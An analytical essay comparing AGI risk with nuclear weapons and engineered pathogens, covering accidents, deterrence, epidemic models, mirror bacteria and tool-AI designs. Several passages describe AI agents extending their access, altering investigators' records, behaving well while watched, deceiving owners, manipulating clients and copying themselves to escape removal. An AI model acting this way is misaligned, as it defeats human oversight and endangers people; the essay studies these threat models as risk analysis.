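Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, and defenders of the proliferation argument expect a catastrophe to begin in a similar way, without anyone ordering it. A nuclear bomb destroys a city only after someone decides to use it. A stock of pathogens can cause an outbreak through an attack or a leak. A company with a misaligned AGI might cause a catastrophe just by running it for its ordinary purpose, such as research or managing a business.

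### Attackers and people who make mistakes

Bostrom's type 1 vulnerability depends on the few people who want destruction, whether out of hatred, for extortion, under a delusion or just to see what would happen. Because such people are rare, the danger varies heavily with how many actors have the means. Bostrom writes that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to do so.

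Would-be attackers have also tended to lack skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more money than almost any terrorist group, yet its anthrax attack on Tokyo in 1993 failed. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) found only one successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the American anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators concluded that the sender was a government researcher who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory.

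A catastrophe caused by mistake does not require the rare combination of skill and malice. Any builder competent enough to make an AGI could make a misaligned one, including one who would be horrified by the result. This moves the danger from type 1 towards type 0, in which people cause a disaster without meaning to. It also makes measures aimed at bad intentions less useful. Bostrom suggests background checks on staff in some biological laboratories, but a well-meaning builder of AGI would pass such a check.

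### Twenty holders and twenty builders

If twenty states hold a weapon and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of deciding to use it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent. If twenty builders each have a 5 per cent chance of running a misaligned AGI, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

These inputs are invented, and the results change a great deal with them.

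| Assumptions | Chance of at least one use or one misaligned AGI |
|---|---|
| 20 holders, 0.1% each per year, for one year | 2% |
| The same holders, for 50 years | 63% |
| 20 builders, 5% each, independent | 64% |
| 20 builders, 0.5% each, independent | 10% |
| 20 builders using a shared method that has a 10% chance of being flawed; if it is, each fails half the time | 10% |
| 20 builders who all succeed or all fail, with a 5% chance of failure | 5% |

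The comparison between 2 and 64 per cent is partly misleading, because the first figure covers one year and the second covers each builder's whole project. Over fifty years, the weapon holders' total risk is almost the same as the builders'. A slow risk is still preferable, because governments have decades to reduce it.

The rest of the difference comes from assuming that a builder is fifty times as likely to make a mistake as a state is to attack in a given year. If builders failed one time in 200 instead of one in 20, the total would fall to about 10 per cent. A shared method also lowers the total. In the fifth row, each builder still has a 5 per cent chance of failure on average, but the chance of at least one failure is much lower because nearly all the failures happen together. If they do, about ten misaligned systems appear at once.

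Decisions to use weapons are not independent either, because one nuclear strike may provoke another. No figure in the table is the chance of a worldwide catastrophe. If only a fifth of misaligned AGIs were both willing and able to cause one, as in the earlier example, the 64 per cent figure for builders would fall to 18 per cent.

### What deterrence can reach

Deterrence may help explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Each superpower kept enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker, so a leader considering an attack had to expect to lose his own country. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that such threats are credible only when the stakes are high enough. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly claim that it would risk a Russian counterstrike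 to defend Ukraine.

A threat of retaliation does not deter a builder who wrongly believes that an AGI is safe, because the builder sees the AGI as a new product rather than an attack that could provoke retaliation. If a misaligned AGI would kill everyone, a builder who understood the danger would already stand to lose as much as any retaliation could take.

Threats can still affect the decisions that come before a mistake. A government could punish a company for skipping safety tests, whether or not anything went wrong. Similarly, Klyman and Piliero think countries could be held responsible for catastrophic AI systems, just as the Outer Space Treaty holds them responsible for what their companies do in space. This might deter recklessness, which is a choice, but it would not prevent an honest error by a builder who followed every rule. The penalties would also have to come before the worst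 outcome, because nobody could impose them afterward.

Punishment also requires knowing whose system caused the harm, and even OpenAI was slow to suspect its own agents. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), writes that the victim of sabotage or a cyberattack against an AGI project may likewise not know whom to punish.

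Stronger deterrence can make accidents more likely. Bostrom notes that the United States for a time kept nuclear bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground, and that this raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. In January 1961 a bomber on such a flight broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which completed most of its arming steps. Goldstein and Salib worry that states afraid of a rival's AGI will turn to "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone stops them. Such a system might leave nobody in a position to recognise a false alarm.

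### Builders who would share the disaster

A company that loses control of an AGI could not expect to escape the harm, whereas a state that attacks another hopes that the harm will fall on the enemy. AGI builders therefore have a strong motive for care. When Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. If every builder of AGI took the danger as seriously, 5 per cent might be far too high.

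The people who handle a pathogen are usually the first to catch it. Fear for their own lives evidently makes them more careful, but laboratory accidents suggest that it does not make them careful enough. Manheim and Lewis cite a review that found 423 infections in the American biological weapons programme between 1943 and 1969. Present risks are probably lower, because much of that work predated modern safety equipment and many vaccines. But a researcher at the University of New Mexico had an accident with anthrax in 2003, and the same laboratory had another accident the next year.

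Ignorance weakens the motive because a builder cannot guard against a flaw that nobody has noticed. Before the Castle Bravo test, scientists predicted a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, but the explosion reached 15. A very low calculated risk is therefore less trustworthy than it seems. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 100 chance that the calculation is wrong, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The real risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure.

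Disbelief in the danger has a similar effect. Suppose every builder has a 5 per cent chance of failure, their estimates of that chance vary widely, and each would stop if its own estimate exceeded 1 per cent. Only the builders who badly underestimate the danger would go ahead. Competition makes this worse, because a builder who does see the danger may still go ahead for fear of a rival.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the same collection, argues that companies already cut corners for this reason. He says outside experts now get a few days or weeks to test a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months, though he accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if competitors do so.

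Sarah Kreps, the collection's first author, thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because states are most likely to misjudge their rivals while progress is hidden. She is mostly worried about governments starting a war because they misread each other, while Brundage is more concerned about builders misjudging their own systems. Openness could help with both problems, but speed leaves builders less time to find a flaw in their systems.

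### Accidents with earlier technologies

Dangerous pathogens also usually escape by accident. Manheim and Lewis list 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016, and only six entries in their table are attacks or tests on people, several of those only alleged. They consider the list a lower bound because laboratories have good reasons not to disclose mistakes. They do not conclude that accidents are the greater danger, because one successful attack could be far worse than many small leaks. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths.

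One of the worst accidents happened in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where a military plant was producing anthrax for weapons. In early April 1979, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran as usual for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Staff had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance.

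Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a system for detecting biological attacks, gives 68 deaths among 77 confirmed cases, possibly from only several milligrams of spores. The real toll is unknown because the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted the accident thirteen years later. The plant had been making a weapon that nobody had decided to use, and the leak occurred during ordinary production.

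The H1N1 influenza virus disappeared from the human population in 1957. In 1977 it reappeared in north-eastern China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world, causing mostly mild illness in young people who had never encountered it. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, its genes were almost identical to those of strains isolated in 1950. A virus that had been passing from person to person would have changed much more, so someone had probably kept this one in storage.

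How the virus escaped is less certain. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, conclude that the epidemic was probably not natural, but describe several hypotheses about its origin. Dhawan and colleagues favour an accident in vaccine research, partly because many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a trait associated with work on live vaccines. A year before the epidemic, experts at a World Health Organization meeting had urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain. They had heard of plans to test some, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. If a vaccine project started the epidemic, the people responsible were trying to protect the public from influenza.

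A vaccine accident in 1955 is closer still to running a misaligned AGI. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues report that about 120,000 doses were contaminated, and that 164 people suffered severe paralysis and ten died. The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, and regulators had licensed it within a day under political pressure, although a Swedish researcher had presented evidence that the method of killing the virus did not work. Doctors then used the vaccine as its makers intended. After cases rose sharply, the authorities were able to withdraw it the same month because a vaccine cannot act to prevent its own withdrawal.

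Nuclear accidents have more often involved false information. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

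A launch in either case would have required a decision, but a mistaken one. Deterrence offers little protection against such mistakes, since the prospect of a nuclear attack cannot restrain a leader who believes that one has already begun. These mistakes alone could account for the 0.1 per cent in the earlier calculation, if a state had one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1 in 100 chance of acting on it.

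### Stored weights and stored vials

People who say that a bomb does nothing until someone uses it, while an AGI acts on its own, are comparing a stored weapon with a running AI. Model weights stored on a disk do nothing, just like a pathogen in a freezer. A running AGI is better compared to a released pathogen or, while its builder can still switch it off, to one that technicians are handling in a laboratory.

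| State | Nuclear weapon | Pathogen | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | Warhead in a bunker | Frozen vial | Weights on a disk |
| In ordinary use | Missile on alert | Culture in a laboratory or factory | System running on its builder's computers |
| Beyond the owner's control | Missile in flight | Outbreak | System running where its builder cannot stop it |

Storage can fail for any of the three, through theft or a mistake. In 2004 and 2005, a supplier of laboratory test kits sent samples of H2N2, an influenza virus that had stopped circulating in 1968, to more than 6,000 laboratories. Manheim and Lewis record no infections. The virus could not harm anyone while it stayed in its containers, and health authorities told the laboratories to destroy it.

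The contrast is weaker in a like-for-like comparison than its defenders suggest, particularly for pathogens. The remaining difference comes mostly from people's reasons for owning each technology. A nuclear weapon can deter an enemy without leaving its silo, so its owner can keep it locked up and still get most of the benefit. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former American security official, who wants to find the equivalent for AI.

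An AGI in storage is worth nothing to its builder. A company would want to run it all day, in many copies and with access to real systems, so preventing it from acting would also remove the reason for building it. The same is partly true of pathogens, because a laboratory has to grow a virus to study it or make a vaccine. Safeguards for both therefore have to work during use, and the builder or laboratory has to notice when one is missing. At Sverdlovsk, the machines ran for hours before anyone noticed that a safeguard was missing.

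## Copying and planning compared in engineered pathogens and AI

An engineered virus that spreads from person to person copies itself without an operator. This makes it the hardest case for the claim that AGI is unlike earlier dangerous technologies. Joy put engineered organisms in the same class as robots because both could copy themselves. An AGI might still differ from a virus because it could plan as well as copy itself. A technology can have either ability, both or neither, which gives four cases.

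| | Does not plan | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Does not copy itself | Nuclear bomb | Human dictator, or a single AI that cannot copy itself |
| Copies itself | Engineered pathogen | AGI that can replicate |

A bomb can neither copy itself nor plan. Its danger comes from its stored energy and the people who decide to release it. A dictator can plan but has one body and one lifetime, so he needs thousands of people to carry out his plans, and some may desert or kill him. An AI that could not copy itself might plan better than any dictator, but its opponents would only have to find and switch off one system.

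A pathogen does more harm as it copies itself and spreads, but how much more depends on the harm each infection does. Cold viruses, for example, copy themselves very well but kill few people. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt therefore asks whether risky research in the life sciences could allow genetic material to spread exponentially across much of the world, and whether it could make such material more harmful.

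If an AGI could both copy itself and plan, copying would give it many workers and make it hard to remove, while planning would determine what the workers did. Planning matters more here because an AI that plans well and can access its own weights may decide to copy itself, but a virus cannot learn to plan, however well it spreads.

### Why epidemics leave survivors

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. In the growth model used earlier for copies of an AI, R0 is *b*/*d*, the rate of copying divided by the rate of removal. An epidemic can grow only if R0 is above 1, and even then it may die out early by chance, as a few AI copies might.

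As an epidemic grows, fewer people remain who can be infected. With an R0 of 2, the number of cases begins to fall once half the population has caught the disease, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average. Those who are already ill continue to pass it on, so the final total is well above half. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives this total as follows. Suppose the epidemic eventually infects a share *z* of a population of *N* people.

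1. Each infected person passes the disease on R0 times on average, counting contacts with people who have already had it. That makes R0·*z*·*N* transmissions, or R0·*z* for each member of the population.
2. If the transmissions fall on people at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0·*z*).
3. The people who receive none are the ones who escape infection, and their share is 1 − *z*.

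Therefore

*z* = 1 − exp(−R0·*z*).

Since *z* appears on both sides, the usual method is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with each result. With an R0 of 2 and a first guess of 1, the results are 0.86, 0.82 and 0.81, and they settle at about 0.80.

| R0 | Share infected | People who escape, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion |
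| 3 | 94% | 480 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 360,000 |

Some people escape infection at any value of R0. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) shows that this is also true when people differ from one another. The simple equation assumes that everyone mixes at random, is equally susceptible and does nothing to avoid infection, so a real epidemic will usually infect fewer people than it predicts. According to *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026), uneven susceptibility lowers the total number infected if average susceptibility stays the same.

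In the earlier example of AI copies, R0 was also 2, but the population persisted because machines cleared of one copy could receive another, whereas people who recover from a disease are usually immune for a time. Fixing the flaw in a computer is like making a person immune, but an AGI could make the computer susceptible again by finding another flaw, while a virus would need a random mutation to get past a person's immunity.

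The limit does not rule out a catastrophe, because a pathogen can cause one without infecting everyone. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. An unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 2 would reach it if the disease killed about 19 per cent of the people it infected. The survivors matter much more if the concern is extinction.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

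Epidemics also change as they spread, and the best-known example began in Australia in 1950. Myxoma virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit, but it is lethal to European rabbits. Researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in south-eastern Australia, hoping to control a population that probably numbered in the hundreds of millions. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how the virus seemed to die out, then reappeared in December and spread over much of the region. It killed up to 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and some local populations disappeared.

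*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains were dominant within two years, even though people kept releasing virulent virus. These strains still killed at least 90 per cent of infected rabbits, but the rabbits took longer to die, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and carry it to other rabbits. The mildest strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them. For about thirty years, the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits.

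Meanwhile the wild rabbits were becoming resistant. Researchers took previously uninfected rabbits from one site in New South Wales and infected them with a standard strain. Over seven years, or about seven generations, the share that died fell from 90 to 26 per cent. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, followed resistance across Australia up to 1995. It rose quickly, stayed level for ten years, then rose again after people introduced rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus.

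The modelling in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* suggests why populations may recover from epidemics more often than from other threats. An epidemic misses some individuals, who keep the population going while helpful genes spread. A stress that affects every individual all the time leaves no unaffected individuals to sustain the population.

Diseases do not always become milder, however. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. Some of these strains killed faster than the one released in 1950. The paper interprets the change as an adaptation to resistant rabbits.

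None of this would help people much. Seven human generations take nearly two centuries, and Esvelt says in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that selection for a less lethal virus "would not happen fast enough for humanity's liking". Even among rabbits, the virus killed about 99 per cent in Britain, and the population in Australia's farming areas was still perhaps 5 per cent of its former size in the early 1990s.

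### Selection and planning

Myxoma virus adapted without any model of rabbits, mosquitoes or the future. Random mutations produced slightly different viruses, and those that reached more rabbits left more descendants. An AGI could predict which change would work and try that one first.

Planning can be much faster than mutation and selection. The milder strains of myxoma took up to two years to dominate, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face found ways to extend their access within hours. One agent's discovery could also help all the others as soon as it appeared on the message board, while a useful mutation spreads mainly through the descendants of the virus in which it occurred.

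Selection also cannot favor a strain for a benefit that comes only later. Kerr and colleagues reason that the milder strains must have competed slightly worse than the original virus inside the rabbits where they arose, and that most such variants would have vanished by chance because a mosquito carries so few virus particles. The strains that succeeded spread better between rabbits straight away. A planner, by contrast, can accept a loss now for a gain later. If an AGI expected people to remove its copies at the first sign of trouble, it might behave well for months while the copies were few.

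Viruses can spread unnoticed without any plan. One of the pandemic scenarios from RAND, an American research institute, is a "silent" one in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. But a virus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and once laboratories have a test for it, it cannot recognise the test and change its behaviour. An AGI could behave differently when it thought someone was watching, and could alter the records that investigators rely on, as some of OpenAI's agents practised doing.

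Engineered pathogens and AGI also differ in how they can respond to a defence. Esvelt recommends respirators for essential workers and germicidal lights that he says can remove more than 90 per cent of pathogens from air and surfaces in seconds. Neither measure requires knowing which virus is coming. An airborne virus blocked by a good respirator cannot choose another way to reach the wearer. An AGI that failed to break into a computer could look for another flaw, deceive the owner, or buy access from someone else. It might also read about a software patch before most people had installed it.

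Selection has some advantages over planning. It can find solutions that nobody understands, and it tests all of them in the real world, while a plan may rest on a false belief. A virus population is also varied, so a defence that stops most of it may miss some strains. In Australia, strains of very different severity kept circulating for decades. By contrast, copies of an AI with identical weights may all fall for the same trick.

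A population of AI copies could also undergo selection. If copies edited their instructions or passed on different notes, those that spread best would become more common, regardless of the original AI's goal. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, have begun to derive indicators of risk from the models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. Unlike a virus, which cannot decide to stop evolving, an AGI that cared about its goal would have a reason to prevent such drift, for example by checking that each copy was exact.

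### Reaching the people who are left

Suppose an island community hears of a lethal epidemic and closes its harbour. The virus can then reach the island only if an infected person or animal happens to arrive. An AGI with the goal of killing the islanders could detect that they had survived and try another method.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examined this difference with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal. They also thought an AI could spread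 them around the world quickly, but it would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

The team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help it, hid what it was doing, and kept operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers this very hard but not impossible, and says none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

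Vermeer's last remark means that an AI would have to work deliberately to cause extinction, but he accepts that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that once an AI had taken control from humanity, it would have as long as it liked to deal with the survivors, and that many historical genocides show how easily those in control can kill a population. This is a good answer to the arithmetic about survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, which Vermeer's conditions about physical systems and human help make difficult.

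An AGI might also not want to kill everyone. If it wanted to avoid being switched off, it would have a reason to pursue people who could threaten it or build a rival, but little reason to search remote islands for fishermen. But it might still kill the fishermen as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Vermeer's requirement that an AI adopt extinction as an objective is therefore stricter than necessary for Yudkowsky's argument.

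An AGI might use pathogens as weapons, as in Yudkowsky's story of DNA ordered over the internet. An AGI with a pathogen could do whatever the pathogen alone would do and then act against the survivors, but it would need laboratories or people for the physical work. Better pandemic surveillance, which Vermeer recommends, would therefore remove one of the AGI's options as well as protect people from human attackers and natural outbreaks.

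### When a person supplies the plan

A human designer can do much of the planning that a virus cannot. Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) describes an essay in which the biologist Roger Brent and two co-authors call the coronavirus "an unthinking adversary" and ask what thinking adversaries might produce. Esvelt worries less about new designs than about how someone might release existing viruses.

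A natural pandemic normally begins in one place. Esvelt argues that a person with several suitable viruses could release them at several travel hubs at once, starting more pandemics than would naturally occur in a century. Vaccines would arrive too late, even if a programme could produce them within 100 days. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says the Omicron variant of the coronavirus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it.

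In 2022, Esvelt knew of no virus likely to cause a new pandemic if someone released it. He feared that research meant to prevent pandemics would identify one, and expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would each be able to start a pandemic alone. He argues that deterrence works on states and somewhat on extremists, but not on "zealots", who want mass death for its own sake. He puts the chance that a zealot would release any given publicly identified virus at 1 per cent a year, which he calls conservative. That figure is a judgement based on a few historical cases, including Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist but failed in its biological attacks.

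An attacker's planning mostly ends once the virus is released. The attacker can't redirect or recall it, and arresting the attacker doesn't affect the epidemic. Esvelt thinks pandemic viruses would be strategically useless to states because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. An AGI that obeyed its owner could choose its targets and change course, so more states would want one. This supports premise 1 of the proliferation argument, that the ability to build AGI will spread.

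In other ways the pathogen is more dangerous. It needs no electricity, money or computer chips, whereas governments may be able to control AI through its need for chips. The pathogen's hosts feed and repair themselves, and carry it onto aeroplanes. Each new infection also demands far less of its host than a large AI model demands of a computer. AI copies would depend on power stations and factories that people now run, so an AGI that killed most people before it could run them itself would lose its supply of power and hardware. An AGI could foresee this and wait, but waiting would give people time to notice it.

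A government cannot bargain with a virus, but it might be able to bargain with an AGI that has goals, by offering something the AGI wants or threatening something it values. Unlike a virus, though, an AGI might deceive the government or make better threats of its own, and bargaining would help only if it could do neither.

### Mirror bacteria

An organism that copies itself might cause extinction without any plan if the usual limits on epidemics did not apply. In the simplest models, a disease spreads less easily as its hosts become scarce, so it dies out before they do. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, give three reasons why this may not happen. Another species, or the environment, may act as a reservoir for the disease. Transmission may depend on the proportion of hosts infected rather than on how crowded the hosts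 are, as with sexually transmitted diseases. And a very small population may die out by chance.

A skin fungus keeps infecting vulnerable frog species as they decline because it spreads through water and can live in tadpoles and in species that tolerate it. McCallum and colleagues cite estimates that it has wiped out more than 70 species of amphibian and endangered about 500. But *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a paper on a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reported no known case of a pathogen restricted to one host species driving that species entirely to extinction. For humans, the worrying case would be a pathogen that also thrived outside human hosts.

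Mirror bacteria might be such a pathogen. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that immune systems, predators and most medicines work on molecules of the natural shape, so mirror bacteria could evade them and spread through the living world.

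Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned against trying. Two of the 38 authors had won Nobel Prizes, and some had spent years working towards the technology. Members of the group estimate in Think Global Health that scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years.

If their fears are correct, mirror bacteria would escape several of the limits on an ordinary epidemic. They could persist in the environment when human hosts became scarce, and might infect many other species. People who isolated themselves from each other would still be in contact with soil, water and plants, where the bacteria could already be present. The bacteria could therefore infect survivors without having to search for them.

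These fears may be exaggerated. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* supports preventing the bacteria but notes that they would start at a disadvantage, because they could use fewer of the nutrients found in nature. According to the Russian-language kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have also suggested that the reversed shape might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Nobody can settle these questions by observation without making the organism. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, calls the risks uncertain and concludes that "it is best not to find out".

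Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detection may become easier. Finding the bacteria would not remove them, however. In their RAND strategy, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies" and concentrate on stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. This is also the aim of the proliferation argument, but they propose to achieve it through laws, treaties and international engagement.

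Mirror bacteria should be easier to prevent than AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that early nuclear weapons gave their owners an advantage, while mirror bacteria seem to offer few benefits to anyone. A company loses little by giving up mirror bacteria, since it can still make useful mirror-image molecules for medicines, but an AGI developer would have to give up the product it exists to build.

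Mirror bacteria weaken the claim that a worldwide catastrophe requires planning. They do not support critics' argument that the world has already lived with an equivalent danger, because mirror bacteria have never existed.

### Differences of kind and of degree

If a pathogen could match an AGI in some respect by becoming more contagious, more lethal or hardier, the difference between them in that respect is one of degree.

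| Respect | Kind or degree | Which is worse in this respect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Degree | Pathogens at present |
| Share of people it can reach | Degree, if mirror bacteria are possible | Unclear |
| Dependence on outside supplies | Degree, since both need hosts | Pathogens, because their hosts maintain themselves |
| Response to a new defence | Kind | AGI, which can look for a way around it |
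| Cooperation between distant copies | Kind | AGI |
| Use of other weapons | Kind | AGI |
| Ability to bargain | Kind | Pathogens, unless the AGI deceives people |

Engineered pathogens and AI differ at most in degree in their ability to copy themselves. Esvelt considers a self-spreading technology less dangerous if it is slow, easy to detect and easy to counter, and he puts gene drives in that group. Current AI agents are mostly slow on cheap hardware, and they are easier to detect than a symptomless infection. An AGI might be faster or harder to detect, but so might a new pathogen.

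Every difference in kind that gives an AGI an advantage over a pathogen comes from strategic agency, which a human attacker also has. A zealot who watched the response to one virus and then released another would be adapting by planning. The attacker and the virus together would resemble a replicating AGI, except that only one person would be planning, and that person needs sleep and can be caught. Each copy of an AGI could plan, so catching one would not stop the others from planning.

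An AGI that can plan differs in kind from a pathogen, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. Influenza kills many people every year without any planning, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face killed nobody even though they could plan. How much planning adds to the danger depends on how well the AGI plans compared with the people trying to stop it.

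## Whether autonomy comes with general capability

An AGI differs from a pathogen mainly because it could plan and then act on its plans. An AGI built to plan but not to act would be more like a very good adviser. Several researchers have proposed such designs. Others doubt that builders and customers would stay satisfied with an adviser, or that a system trained to be useful would remain one.

### Designs that leave the acting to people

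The best-known proposal is "tool AI". *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no aim of its own that it could advance by tricking the driver.

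In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both use the data they have to calculate which action would best serve a given aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that AGI would probably be a tool by default. If a tool AGI running a project needed more data, it would display what to collect and why, then calculate again once people had collected it.

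*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes getting general ability from many limited systems, called comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents, another might simulate aircraft wings, and others might develop new services as people need them. Together they could do almost any task, though none would have an aim beyond its own task.

Suppose a customer wants a new machine. One service discusses it with the customer, and another turns the rough idea into a technical specification. Others generate designs, simulate them and score the results. The customer then chooses one. None of these services has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

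Drexler applies the same approach to an example from Soares, who had imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer and responded by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one generic system. He expects separate services to develop techniques, model cells and compare proposals. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutional rules usually require already.

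An adviser could still cause trouble by manipulating its client. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if the client follows it and plan B is worth 60, but the client has a 30 per cent chance of following A and a 90 per cent chance of following B. An adviser rewarded for actual results would recommend B, since 0.9 × 60 is more than 0.3 × 100, but it would do even better by frightening the client into accepting A. Drexler would score each plan as if the client had already accepted it. A would then score 100 and B 60, and the adviser would gain nothing from persuasion. He concedes that competition between developers could still favour appealing advice over good advice, as it does with news.

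In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI must have intelligence, goals and the means to act to be dangerous in the way they fear. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have the intelligence but almost no means to act, and they want to keep goals out of it from the start of training.

It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and estimates how likely the answer is by averaging over the theories. In simplified form,

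P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(theory) × P(*Y* | *X*, theory).

If two theories have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and an answer has a 90 per cent chance of being true under the first and a 20 per cent chance under the second, the system's output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69 per cent. Each question has one correct output, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next. A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, for example in an election, so users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

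In a research project, the Scientist AI would suggest the experiments most likely to show which of its theories was right. People would carry them out and add the results to the data. The system could also act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work on the design there, say it aims to separate understanding from any preference about how the world unfolds. In July 2026 LawZero released a mathematical argument for the design's safety, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later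 that month, LawZero (2026) said that computing resources donated by Nvidia would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Scientist AI was evidently not yet complete, so nobody could compare it with an agent.

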